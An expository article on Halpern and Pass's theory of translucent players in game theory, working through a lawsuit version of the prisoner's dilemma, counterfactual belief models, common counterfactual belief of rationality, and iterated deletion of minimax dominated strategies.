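# Game theory with translucent players

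## What a translucent player is

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people choose. Game theorists usually treat players as opaque, meaning that if one player changes her strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass dropped this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013). A translucent player believes that others may detect a change in her strategy and respond to it. This belief can give her a selfish reason to cooperate in situations where an opaque player has none.

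Halpern and Pass start with the example of two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. A lawsuit earns the firm that brings it a small sum r and costs its target a large sum p. Each firm must first discuss the matter with its board behind closed doors, but both firms know that boardroom decisions sometimes leak.

Halpern and Pass leave the amounts as variables. Suppose that r = 1, p = 20, the probability of a leak is 0.1, and firm 1 expects firm 2 not to sue. If firm 1 sues, there is a 90% chance that its plan stays secret and it gains 1. There is a 10% chance that firm 2 learns of the plan and sues back, which leaves firm 1 with 1 − 20 = −19. The expected result of suing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1, and the result of not suing is 0, so firm 1 does not sue. By the same calculation, firm 2 does not sue either.

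The detection probability α is the chance a firm assigns to the other firm noticing its change of plan. Holding back is better whenever αp > r, which with these payoffs means whenever α is above 5%. If a lawsuit reduced its target's payoff by only 5, α would have to be above 20%, so the result depends a good deal on the size of the penalty.

Firm 1's calculation also depends on what it expects firm 2 to do. It expects firm 2 to sue if the plan leaks. This is easy to justify, because a firm that is being sued anyway earns 1 by suing back and so loses nothing by retaliating. Firm 1 also expects firm 2 to hold back if nothing leaks, which is harder to justify. If firm 1 were certain that firm 2 would sue in any case, a leak could not make things worse, and firm 1 would sue too. Translucency therefore makes restraint possible between selfish firms but does not guarantee it. When it does work,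 both firms gain from the leaks, and Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

### The same firms with sealed boardrooms

Without the leaks, the two firms are playing a standard normal-form game. Such a game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies, or strategy profile. The players choose once, and nobody sees the others' choices first. Here are the payoffs in the lawsuit game, with firm 1's first in each cell:

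| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |
| **Firm 1 sues** | 1, −20 | −19, −19 |

Firm 1 does not know what firm 2 will do, so it has a belief, which in game theory means a probability for each of firm 2's possible actions. A strategy is a best response to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff given that belief. Suppose firm 1 thinks that firm 2 will sue with probability q. Firm 1's expected payoff is −20q if it holds back and 1 − 20q if it sues, so suing is better by 1 whatever q is.

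One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. Suing strictly dominates holding back, so no belief makes holding back a best response. Both firms therefore sue, and each ends up with −19 when it could have had 0. Both suing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

The lawsuit game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the dilemma at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a deal. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would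 do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) compares the theory with experiments using a version of the prisoner's dilemma defined by two numbers, b and c, where b > c > 0. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, she gets −c and the defector gets b.

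The lawsuit game fits this description with b = 20 and c = 1, because a firm that holds back gives up a gain of 1 and spares the other firm a loss of 20. Adding 19 to every payoff in the table gives exactly the b and c version, and adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how strategies compare.

### The premise that translucency removes

The usual argument is that a rational player defects because defecting yields c more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields b and cooperating yields b − c. If the other player defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −c.

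Besides relying on the payoffs, this argument assumes that the other player's choice is the same whichever option one takes. Each comparison is therefore between payoffs in the same column of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the premise in causal terms, as the claim that a player cannot affect what her accomplice does.

Halpern and Pass drop only this premise. The values of b and c are unchanged, the players still meet once with no binding contract, and each still wants to maximize her own expected payoff. Within each column, defection still yields c more than cooperation. But a translucent player who considers defecting expects that her switch may move the other player from cooperation to defection, which would change the column. She therefore has to compare b − c, the payoff from mutual cooperation, with a weighted average of b (if the other player still cooperates)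 and 0 (if both defect).

In the extreme case, a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects b − c from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so she cooperates. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, the longer version of their paper, use this case to show why ordinary dominance no longer settles what a rational player does. A strategy can pay less than another against every action of the other player and still be the best choice, given what the player believes would happen if she switched.

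In the lawsuit example the dependence is causal, since news travels from one boardroom to the other. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a chooser and a reliable predictor, instead concerns a correlation between two choices when no news passes between those making them.

A player can only change strategy if it has one to begin with, so Capraro and Halpern assume that each player has an intended strategy. A deviation is a switch from that strategy to another. Firm 1, for example, intends to hold back and considers what would happen if it sued instead. It is translucently rational if it believes that holding back will serve it at least as well as any deviation would, allowing for the other firm's response to the deviation.

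A player is translucent because of what she believes, even if the belief is mistaken. If firm 1 thinks the boardroom leaks, it holds back even when the room is soundproof. Capraro and Halpern stress that their results do not depend on what the other player would actually do on noticing a deviation, so they can apply the theory to people who cannot see each other. This also makes the theory harder to check, because an experimenter can record what people chose much more easily than what they thought would have happened if they had chosen otherwise.

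A person's face can reveal her plans, just as a boardroom leak can reveal a company's. Halpern and Pass suggest that a player may fear that her guilt over defecting will show, and they point to bodily signs of deception such as widened pupils. Capraro and Halpern add the "tells" of poker players, the habits of betting and demeanor that give away a hand. These examples make it plausible that people are sometimes translucent when they meet in person, but they do not establish how large α is.

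Halpern and Pass keep the original, finite game and put the whole chain of reactions into a player's belief about where things would end up if she switched strategies. They considered writing the leaks into the game as extra moves, but found this awkward. A firm would make a plan, a signal might reach its rival, the rival might revise its own plan, that revision might leak in turn, and so on. Nothing limits the number of leaks and replies, so a strategy would become an infinite object, and the description of the game would have to include probabilities for all the signals. It is also unclear what it means for a firm to "intend" to sue if it may revise its plan when it hears something, or merely suspects that the other side has changed course.

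The drawback of this simplicity is that the payoff table does not contain the probability α of a leak, so the players' belief about it has to come from somewhere else. A modeller who can choose α freely can make cooperation in the lawsuit game look rational or irrational at will. Such an explanation is therefore only as good as the independent reasons for thinking that players hold that belief.

### Repetition, altruism and communication

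Selfish players can also cooperate if they play the game repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defection in one round by defecting in the next, and fear of this may keep both players cooperating. The two firms play only once, so any retaliation must come within that play, when firm 2 changes its plan before either firm has acted. Translucency therefore also avoids a problem that arises in repeated games when the players know how many rounds there will be. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

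Altruism changes the payoffs. Suppose firm 1 counts every unit that firm 2 gains or loses as worth w units of its own. If it sues, it gains 1 and firm 2 loses 20, which firm 1 counts as a loss of 20w, so it holds back if w is above 0.05. The leak probability happens to have the same threshold, and an altruistic firm and a translucent one may look alike from outside. But the altruistic firm still holds back in a soundproof boardroom, or when it is certain that firm 2 will sue, while the translucent firm sues in both cases.

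Capraro and Halpern see it as a feature of their approach that a player's utility can still equal her material payoff. Models of inequity aversion, for example, lower a player's utility when she ends up with more or less than the others. Capraro and Halpern limit their claim, because a player might instead worry that her friends or neighbours will hear that she defected and think worse of her. Modelling that worry requires a payoff for reputation, which makes the contrast with altruism and related motives less clear.

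Translucency also differs from communication, because players choose to send messages but leak information involuntarily. A promise by firm 1 not to sue doesn't change the payoffs, and if nothing leaks from the boardrooms, firm 1 still gains 1 by breaking it. A contract with a large enough fine would remove the temptation, but only by changing the payoffs, so the firms would no longer face the dilemma.

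Letting one player watch the other is not enough either. Suppose that firm 2 decides after seeing whether firm 1 has sued. Firm 2 then sues in either case, because suing earns it 1 and firm 1 can no longer respond. Firm 1 foresees this and sues as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same outcome in an example from David Hume, in which two farmers could help each other with the harvest on successive days but do not. In the original example, each firm holds back because its own plans might leak. In this version, firm 2 already knows what firm 1 has done, so it has no such leak to fear. Capraro and Halpern conclude that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows the other's choice defects.

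### Where the idea came from

The idea that a player's strategy might become known is nearly as old as game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern raised it in their founding treatise, in a passage that Halpern and Pass quote from the 1947 edition. They noted that the rules require each player to choose without knowing the other's choice, but that one player might still have "found out" the other's strategy, perhaps from earlier plays. In the 1960s Nigel Howard developed the idea into a theory of metagames, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass judge that these hierarchies have not proved useful in applications. In their own approach, a player needs a belief about how the others would respond to her, but does not have to specify how she would respond to them.

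Solan and Yariv, whose work Capraro and Halpern compare with their own, had earlier studied espionage in two-player games where only one player can buy noisy information about the other's planned move. With translucent players, such information is free, and any player may learn about any other. David Gauthier had earlier used the word "translucent" in moral philosophy for people whose dispositions others can partly read.

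Halpern and Pass presented the short version of their paper in Chennai in 2013, at a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge. Bruno Salcedo independently developed a closely related theory the same year. The journal version, *Game theory with translucent players*, is dated 9 November 2018. By then, Capraro and Halpern had applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma and three other games.

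## Counterfactual beliefs and rational choice

Firm 1 chooses not to sue in the lawsuit game because of what it believes would happen if it did. Halpern and Pass express such beliefs mathematically by adding one function to a standard model of what players believe about one another.

### States, beliefs and switches

The model has a finite set of states. A state ω describes one way things might be, including each player's strategy. Player i's strategy at ω is sᵢ(ω), and the other players' strategies are s₋ᵢ(ω).

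Players also have beliefs at each state. Let Pᵢ(ω, ω′) be the probability that player i assigns to ω′ when the true state is ω. Player i must be certain of her own strategy and her own beliefs, but she can be unsure or mistaken about everything else.

The added function is the closest-state function f. For a state ω, a player i and a strategy a, f(ω, i, a) is the state that would result if player i switched to a. It has to meet two conditions:

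- Player i plays a in the state f(ω, i, a).
- If player i already plays a in ω, then f(ω, i, a) is ω itself.

The idea comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analysed sentences such as "If Ann had struck the match, it would have lit." Roughly, this sentence is true if the match lights in the closest possible world where Ann strikes it, meaning the world that otherwise differs least from the actual one. The game model doesn't measure how similar two states are, and any function that meets the two conditions can determine which state counts as "closest". Stalnaker, Robert Aumann and others had already used counterfactuals in game theory, but Halpern and Pass point out that this earlier work always kept the other players' strategies the same in the closest state.

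A player usually doesn't know the true state, so she has to consider what her switch would do in each state she thinks possible. Her counterfactual belief about strategy a is the result. The probability it gives to a state ω″ is

Cᵢ(ω, a, ω″) = the sum of Pᵢ(ω, ω′) over all states ω′ for which f(ω′, i, a) = ω″.

In other words, take each state she considers possible, find where the switch would lead from there, and move the probability to that state.

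Player i is translucently rational at ω if the following inequality holds for every strategy a, where both sums run over all states ω′:

Σ Pᵢ(ω, ω′) × uᵢ(sᵢ(ω), s₋ᵢ(ω′)) ≥ Σ Pᵢ(ω, ω′) × uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(f(ω′, i, a)))

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff. The left side is her expected payoff from the strategy she intends to play, and the right side is her expected payoff from switching to a. The standard definition of a best response differs only in having s₋ᵢ(ω′) on both sides, because it assumes that the others would still play their strategies in ω′ if she switched.

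### The lawsuit game written out

The lawsuit game needs only four states, HH, HS, SH and SS, where H stands for holding back, S for suing, and firm 1's strategy comes first. The table below completes the model by giving each firm's beliefs and the values of f.

| State | Firm 1 is certain of | Firm 2 is certain of | If firm 1 switches | If firm 2 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH** | HH | HH | SS | SS |
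| **HS** | HH | HS | SS | HH |
| **SH** | SH | HH | HH | SS |
| **SS** | SH | HS | HS | SH |

In this model, each firm always expects the other to hold back. If one firm switches to suing, the other sues too, but if it switches to holding back, the other doesn't change what it does.

At HH, firm 1 is certain that the state is HH, so it expects 0 from holding back. If it switched to suing, f leads to SS, where it would get −19. Since 0 ≥ −19, holding back satisfies the inequality. The same is true for firm 2, so both firms are translucently rational at HH.

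Firm 1 is also translucently rational at HS, where firm 2 does in fact sue and firm 1 loses 20, because firm 1 believes that the state is HH and the inequality depends only on its beliefs.

We can change two entries in the table so that, at HH, a switch by firm 1 leads to SH and a switch by firm 2 leads to HS. Neither firm's switch then changes the other's strategy. Firm 1 still expects 0 from holding back but now expects 1 from suing. The inequality would require 0 ≥ 1, so holding back is no longer rational.

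With this change, f respects unilateral deviations, meaning that a player's switch never alters the others' strategies or beliefs. Cooperation then fails whatever the players believe, not just with the beliefs in the table. Under any such f, s₋ᵢ(f(ω′, i, a)) equals s₋ᵢ(ω′), so the inequality becomes the standard definition of a best response. Holding back can never satisfy it because suing strictly dominates holding back.

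The inequality involves only firm 2's strategy. The requirement that firm 2's beliefs also stay the same matters for common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR), which depends on whether firm 1 believes firm 2 would still be rational after the switch.

### Small chances of a leak

The original example had a 10% chance of a leak, but f always returns exactly one state, so the model must represent Firm 1's uncertainty about a leak as uncertainty about which state the firm is in.

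To do this, we split HH into two states, HH-leak and HH-quiet, and in each both firms plan to hold back. In HH-leak, news of a switch would get out, so a switch by either firm leads to SS. In HH-quiet, the news would not get out, so a switch by firm 1 leads to SH and a switch by firm 2 leads to HS. A firm that is certain of HH in the table now gives probability 0.1 to HH-leak and 0.9 to HH-quiet. A switch that leads to HH in the table now leads to HH-quiet.

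Now, Firm 1's counterfactual belief about suing assigns probability 0.1 to SS and 0.9 to SH. The firm therefore expects a payoff of −1 from suing, as in the informal calculation, and does not sue.

The longer 2018 version of the paper proves that this method always works (Proposition 2.2). Suppose f returns probabilities for several states instead of a single state. The proof replaces the starting state with several copies, one for each state the switch might lead to. It then divides the probability that players gave to the original state among the copies, in the proportions f specified. Repeating this for every state, player and strategy produces a model with a deterministic f. The same statements about what the players do, whether they are rational and what they believe are true in both models.

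This proposition also lets a modeller use a deterministic f for convenience without accepting Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals. That theory picks out a single closest world, so it implies that there is a fact about whether news would have leaked from a board meeting that never took place. One might doubt that there is such a fact, and Lewis's theory leaves room for this doubt by allowing several worlds to be equally close.

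Halpern and Pass also suggest a way to limit how translucent the players are. In their ε-counterfactual structures, switching strategies can change the probability a player gives to any event about the others' strategies and beliefs by at most ε. If ε is 0, the model behaves like one with unilateral deviations, and if ε is 1, there is no limit. An ε of 0.1 is enough for the model with HH-leak and HH-quiet. They left the general study of these structures to later work, so their main theorems place no limit on how extreme players' counterfactual beliefs can be.

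### Beliefs before and after a switch

In the four-state table, what firm 1 believes at HH is oddly at variance with what it would believe after switching. At HH, firm 1 believes that firm 2 would sue if firm 1 did, so its counterfactual belief is that switching would lead to SS. But at SS, firm 1 is certain that the state is SH, where firm 2 holds back.

The definitions allow a player's beliefs about what would happen if he switched strategies to differ from the beliefs he would hold after switching. Halpern and Pass defend this with the example of a player who intends to play a conservative strategy and considers a reckless one. He judges the likely results of recklessness while in a conservative frame of mind. If he actually became reckless, he might judge them differently, and he may not know in advance how. The rationality inequality uses his probabilities from before the switch to determine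 whether recklessness is worthwhile.

A counterfactual structure is strongly appropriate if every player knows her counterfactual beliefs at every state, which means that she would still hold them in any state she thinks the switch might lead to. The lawsuit model becomes strongly appropriate if each firm is always certain of the true state. At HH, firm 1 still compares 0 with −19 and holds back, and at SS it now knows that firm 2 is suing. Halpern and Pass use such a model in one of their proofs, and their characterization theorems hold with or without the stronger requirement.

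With these new beliefs, however, changing two entries would no longer make f respect unilateral deviations. If firm 1 switched from HH to SH, firm 2's strategy would stay the same, but what firm 2 knows would change.

### What the other player detects

The two firms act at the same time, so firm 2 cannot respond to the lawsuit itself. It can only respond to evidence that firm 1 has changed its plan, so the response firm 1 should expect depends on its original plan.

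Capraro and Halpern make this dependence explicit in a simpler version of the model, which has no states and no function f. Each player has a separate belief about what the others will play for every combination of the strategy she intends to play and the one she actually plays. For example, firm 1 has one belief for intending to hold back and doing so, and another for intending to hold back but suing. If it thinks that firm 2 would detect the switch with probability α and then sue, the second belief gives weight 1 − α to what firm 1 expected firm 2 to do anyway and weight α to firm 2 suing. A player is opaque in the special case where her belief depends only on the strategy she intended. This version is easier to apply, but it doesn't describe what players believe about each other's beliefs, so the theorems about common belief need the full model.

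Firm 1's beliefs depend on its intended strategy, so the result it expects from suing does too. In the four-state table, firm 1 expects −19 from suing if it intends to hold back, but if it intended to sue all along, it is at SH and expects to gain 1. The story about leaks does not explain this difference well, because a board that has been planning a lawsuit for months seems at least as likely to leak as one that changed its mind this morning.

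A modeller can repair this by changing the beliefs. Suppose that if firm 1 intends to sue, it is certain of SS, because it expects its plan to be known already. It then expects −19 from suing and −20 from switching to holding back, since firm 2 would still sue. It therefore keeps to its plan, as it also does if it intends to hold back. Either choice is translucently rational, and the theory doesn't determine which intention a firm starts with.

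Capraro and Halpern fill this gap by assuming that people cooperate by default in social dilemmas. They cite experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. The assumption may be reasonable for individuals, but it is much less obvious for the boards of two large companies.

Wolfgang Spohn and Bruno Salcedo each developed theories without intended strategies, in which a player has one belief about the others for each of her own possible actions, whatever she was planning before. Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2 will sue if firm 1 sues and hold back if firm 1 holds back. Firm 1 then compares 0 from holding back with −19 from suing and holds back, and there is no second stable intention. But without a change of plan, the other side has nothing to detect, so the theory needs another reason why the two firms' actions would be correlated.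 Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty.

### What "intending" might mean

In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) distinguish the strategy a player intends from the one she actually plays. The intended strategy could be what she plans to do, as when someone plans to exercise but doesn't, or it could be a default or the stereotypical behaviour of people like her. They illustrate the stereotype with a wealthy voter in Connecticut who votes Democrat although wealthy people there typically vote Republican.

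Bjorndahl and colleagues wanted to model players who care about one another's expectations, such as a player who wants to surprise her opponent, rather than to explain cooperation. Such a model must include the opponent's beliefs about her strategy, but in a standard Bayesian game, beliefs concern only the players' characteristics and other background facts. They therefore include each player's intended strategy in her description, so that her opponent can have beliefs about it while she remains free to do something else. They require the intended and actual strategies to be the same in equilibrium, and show that some games then have no equilibrium.

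The choice of reading matters for translucency. If firm 1's intention is a plan that its board has approved, changing it takes another meeting, and news of that meeting can leak. If a person cooperates by default, the effort of overriding the habit might show on her face. But a voter who departs from a stereotype may never have considered voting any other way, in which case others have no change of mind to detect. The argument from leaks and guilty looks therefore applies to the first two readings but not the third.

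### Where the responses stop

If firm 2 detects a change of plan and changes its own, firm 1 might detect that in turn. Halpern and Pass reply that f gives the steady state reached once all the reactions are over. The 2018 version adds that the player who switched keeps to her new strategy while the others react.

The assumption that a player who switches must keep the new choice prevents an endless series of responses. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants a match switches to heads, and the other notices and chooses tails, the first player would now prefer tails, and the two could keep switching forever. If the first player has to stay with heads, the process ends after one response.

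With three players, holding one player's strategy fixed may not let the other two settle on theirs. Suppose that a switch by player 1 starts a game of matching pennies between players 2 and 3, each of whom can see the other's plans. Whatever they plan, one of them will want to change, but f still has to return a state in which each plays heads or tails.

The function f represents where a player thinks the reactions would end. This is enough to define rational choice, because what a player should do depends on her beliefs. But f does not show that the reactions would end at all, or that they would end where she expects, so judging whether her beliefs are reasonable requires an account of how the reactions unfold.

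### Leaks and spies as moves in the game

Halpern and Pass decided not to write the leaks into the game as moves, the obvious way to give such an account, partly because there is no limit to the number of leaks and responses. A small example shows why one can't stop after the first leak.

Suppose both firms choose a plan. With probability 0.1, firm 2 then learns firm 1's plan and can revise its own, while firm 1 can no longer change its plan. Firm 2 sues whichever plan it learns of, as it does when it moves second. Even if firm 2 would hold back when it learns nothing, firm 1 expects 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −2 from holding back and −1 from suing. Firm 1 therefore sues, although the chance of a leak is the same as before.

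Firm 2 would have a selfish reason to hold back only if its own change of plan might also leak while firm 1 could still respond. Firm 1's response would have to be detectable too, and so on. If there is a last moment at which a firm can revise its plan unseen, it will sue then, whatever it has learned, and the other firm will foresee this. Cooperation between selfish firms therefore requires that there be no such moment, or at least that the firms believe there is none. The function f lets Halpern and Pass avoid describing this endless process, but the example shows how much they are leaving to the players' beliefs.

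The economists Antonio Penta and Peio Zuazo-Garin have studied a different kind of uncertainty, in which players may not know whether they will choose simultaneously or one after the other, with the second player seeing the first's choice. This would not help in the lawsuit game, where both firms sue however likely one is to observe the other. But it can matter when a player's best choice depends on what the other does. For example, if two firms want to adopt the same technical standard but prefer different ones, a firm that may be observed has a reason to choose its own favourite, because a rival that sees the choice will follow it.

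Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, instead let one player buy information about the other. They found that in two-by-two games, apart from degenerate cases, the price determines whether the player buys information but not which information. She also acts on the information as if it were certain, though it is only probably right.

One of Solan and Yariv's applications is the chain-store game, in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate it. Once the firm has entered, fighting costs the incumbent more than accommodating, so a threat to fight isn't credible. But an incumbent that could visibly commit itself to fighting might keep the firm out. Solan and Yariv show that espionage occurs in chain-store models exactly when such a commitment would change the result.

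In *Games with Espionage*, an earlier working paper by Solan and Yariv (1998), some incumbents fight and others accommodate when spying is cheap. If all incumbents behaved the same way, the entrant would already know what to expect and would have no reason to pay a spy.

The same reasoning shows why buying information cannot produce cooperation in the lawsuit game. A firm with a spy in the other's boardroom would sue whatever the spy reported, so it would pay nothing for the report. Solan and Yariv also show that their equilibria with espionage are all correlated equilibria, in which each player acts on a private signal and none would gain by ignoring it. In the lawsuit game, a firm that receives a signal not to sue always gains 1 by suing, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both firms to sue.

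## What common belief in rationality rules out

A firm in the lawsuit game can justify either choice if it may believe anything about how its rival would respond. Game theorists usually narrow such beliefs by assuming that players are rational and expect each other to be rational. For opaque players, this assumption is more than enough to determine what each firm will choose. Halpern and Pass showed that the same kind of assumption rules out much less when players are translucent.

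### Rationalizability

In the following game from Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 6, 6 | 9, 7 |
| **C** | 5, 4 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

If both players are opaque, Ann never chooses A, because B gives her a higher payoff in every column. Bob believes that Ann is rational, so he expects B or C, and F is his best reply to either. Ann can work this out, so she expects F and chooses B. She gets 9 and Bob gets 7.

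David Pearce and Douglas Bernheim each introduced the concept behind this reasoning, rationalizability, in 1984. To show that a strategy is rationalizable, one has to find a set of strategies for each player, one of which contains that strategy. Every strategy in these sets must be a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to strategies in the other players' sets. In Ann and Bob's game, the sets {B} and {F} meet this condition, and no larger sets do. One can also find the rationalizable strategies by removing every strategy that is not a best response to any belief, then repeating this in the smaller game until no more can be removed.

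Common belief of rationality means that all players are rational, all believe that all are rational, all believe that all believe this, and so on without end. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988) proved that opaque players can choose a strategy under common belief of rationality exactly when it is rationalizable. In the lawsuit game, holding back is never a best response, so a rational firm sues whatever it believes about the other firm's rationality, and suing is the only rationalizable strategy.

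### Staying rational after a deviation

Common belief of rationality is about what players actually do and believe. A translucent player also has beliefs about what the others would do if she deviated, and she could think that they are rational but would act irrationally in that case.

Suppose firm 2 has a third option, wrecking both companies at a cost of 100 to each. Firm 1 might believe that firm 2 is rational and intends to hold back, but would wreck both companies if firm 1 sued. Ordinary common belief in rationality permits this belief, even though wrecking the companies is never in firm 2's interest.

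Halpern and Pass exclude such beliefs with a stronger condition, common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR). They build it up in levels:

- A player is at level 1 if she is translucently rational.
- She is at level 2 if she is translucently rational and believes that the others are at level 1 and would still be at level 1 whichever strategy she switched to.
- In general, she is at level k + 1 if she is translucently rational and believes that the others are at level k and would still be there after any switch of hers.

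CCBR holds at a state if every player is at every level there. Under CCBR, firm 1 can no longer fear that firm 2 would wreck both companies, because a firm that did so would not even be at level 1.

The definition does not require a player to believe that she would still be rational after a switch. Halpern and Pass point out that she has no reason to think a strategy she has decided against would have been rational. Suppose firm 1 could also give 100 to a stranger. Its other options never cost it more than 20 in the original game, so giving the money away is irrational whatever firm 1 believes. If firm 1 had to believe that it would be rational after every possible switch, it would have to believe that it would be rational even if it gave away the 100. No state could meet that requirement, so the condition would rule out both holding back and suing.

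The higher levels do, however, restrict how the other players would interpret a player's deviation. If firm 1 is at level 3, it believes that after any switch it made, firm 2 would be at level 2 and so would believe that firm 1 was acting rationally. Firm 2 might notice a change and respond to it, but it could not correctly conclude that firm 1 was giving 100 to a stranger. This is slightly at odds with the story about leaks, since a leak from the boardroom could reveal a foolish plan as easily as a sensible one.

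### Hoping for the best and fearing the worst

The strategies that CCBR rules out depend on the closest-state function f, which gives the state that would result if a player switched strategies. Halpern and Pass prove one theorem for functions that respect unilateral deviations and another without that restriction.

If f respects unilateral deviations, a player's switch to another strategy doesn't change the strategies and beliefs that determine whether the others are rational. A player who believes the others are rational must therefore also believe they would stay rational if she switched, so the counterfactual part of CCBR adds no further requirement. Translucent rationality also reduces to the ordinary best response, as in the previous section. CCBR then permits exactly the rationalizable strategies (Theorem 3.4), which makes the classical theory a special case of the new one.

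For an unrestricted f, the theorem uses a different test for deleting strategies. A strategy a minimax dominates a strategy b if

min uᵢ(a, t) > max uᵢ(b, t),

where the minimum and the maximum each range over all combinations t of the others' remaining strategies. In words, the worst that can happen with a is better than the best that can happen with b. Strict dominance compares two strategies column by column, so a can strictly dominate b even if some of b's payoffs are higher than some of a's. Minimax dominance requires that the two ranges of payoffs do not overlap at all.

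By Theorem 3.13, CCBR permits exactly the strategies that remain after repeatedly deleting minimax dominated strategies, including those that become minimax dominated in the smaller game, until no dominated ones are left.

CCBR excludes every strategy that the procedure deletes. If a minimax dominates b, then a's worst payoff is higher than b's best. A player who intends to play b expects at most b's best payoff, but she would get at least a's worst payoff by switching to a, however the others responded. Playing b is therefore irrational, which covers the first round of deletion. A player at level 2 believes that the others avoid the strategies deleted in round one, both as things stand and if she were to switch. She can ignore those strategies when she compares payoffs, so the same argument covers the second round, and each further level of belief covers one more.

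For the other direction, Halpern and Pass take any combination of surviving strategies and construct beliefs that make it rational. Each player believes that the others are playing whichever surviving strategies are best for her, given her own strategy. She also believes that if she switched, they would play whichever surviving strategies were worst for her after the switch. Because no alternative minimax dominates her strategy, the best payoff from staying is at least as high as the worst payoff from any switch, so her strategy is rational.

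The other players must also be rational in the states Ann fears, so the construction gives them the same kind of beliefs as hers. If Ann switches, Bob plays the surviving strategy that is worst for her. But he believes that she is playing what is best for him, and that she would play what is worst for him if he switched. He is therefore rational too, and the same argument applies at every level of belief.

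These beliefs are odd as an account of detection. In the lawsuit game, firm 1 expects that if it sues, firm 2 will too, but in the construction firm 2 would sue while believing that firm 1 was holding back, so it would not be retaliating. The theorem only requires that some suitable beliefs exist, however, and more natural ones also work in this game. Suppose that a firm that holds back is certain that both firms are holding back, and a firm that sues is certain that both are suing. If firm 1's switch moves the game from both holding back to both suing, firm 2 knows that it is responding to a lawsuit. Both firms are rational in all four states, so CCBR holds in all of them.

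### What the two tests leave

In Ann and Bob's game, A gives Ann at most 4 and C gives her at least 5, so A is deleted first. Without A, D gives Bob at most 4 and E gives him at least 6, so D is deleted too. Deletion stops there because Ann can still get between 6 and 9 from B and between 7 and 8 from C, and Bob's payoffs from E and F overlap in the same way. Four outcomes are therefore possible when the players are translucent, compared with one when they are opaque.

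Fourny explains how Bob could sensibly choose E, which he would never do if he were opaque. Bob believes that Ann is playing C, so he expects 8 from E. He could get 9 from F if she stayed with C, but he thinks she would detect his switch and move to B, which would leave him with 7. Ann's response would be reasonable, since B is her best reply to F.

CCBR rules out neither strategy in the lawsuit game. Holding back yields at most 0 and suing yields at least −19, so suing does not minimax dominate holding back. Suing can yield as much as 1 and holding back as little as −20, so holding back does not minimax dominate suing either. CCBR therefore permits all four outcomes, including those where one firm sues another that wrongly expected it to hold back. It also permits all four outcomes in every prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation always has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

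The procedure can still be powerful in other games. Halpern and Pass give an example in which two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and the player who announced the higher one receives an extra 0.5. If they announce the same number, both receive that number. With k = 4, a player's payoffs are as follows:

| Her number | Other says 1 | Other says 2 | Other says 3 | Other says 4 |
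|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Announcing 1 gives a payoff of 1, and every other number gives at least 1.5, so round one eliminates 1 for both players. The number 2 remains because it can give 2, while 3 and 4 might give only 1.5.

With 1 gone, the first column of payoffs no longer matters. Announcing 2 now always pays 2, while 3 and 4 pay at least 2.5, so round two removes 2. Announcing 3 then always pays 3, while 4 pays at least 3.5, so round three removes 3 and both players announce 4. For any k, the procedure takes k − 1 rounds and leaves only (k, k).

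Opaque players would also end up at (4, 4), so translucency makes no difference to the result here. But the counterfactual requirement in CCBR does, because ordinary common belief of rationality also allows both players to announce 2. If each thinks the other would drop to 1 if she herself went higher, each expects 2 from staying and 1.5 from going higher, so both are rational. CCBR excludes this outcome because nobody could rationally announce 1, and so neither player may believe the other would respond that way.

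### Deletion order and coin tosses

The examples removed every minimax dominated strategy in each round, but Halpern and Pass prove that removing them one at a time, or Ann's before Bob's, would leave the same strategies. Removing some of Bob's strategies cannot lower the worst payoff of any of Ann's strategies or raise the best. So if C minimax dominates A now, it will still do so later. If C has been removed by then, some other strategy minimax dominated C, and that strategy's worst payoff is also above A's best.

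Order independence, meaning that the order of deletion doesn't affect the result, is useful, but not every deletion procedure has it. Deleting weakly dominated strategies, for example, can give different results depending on the order. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

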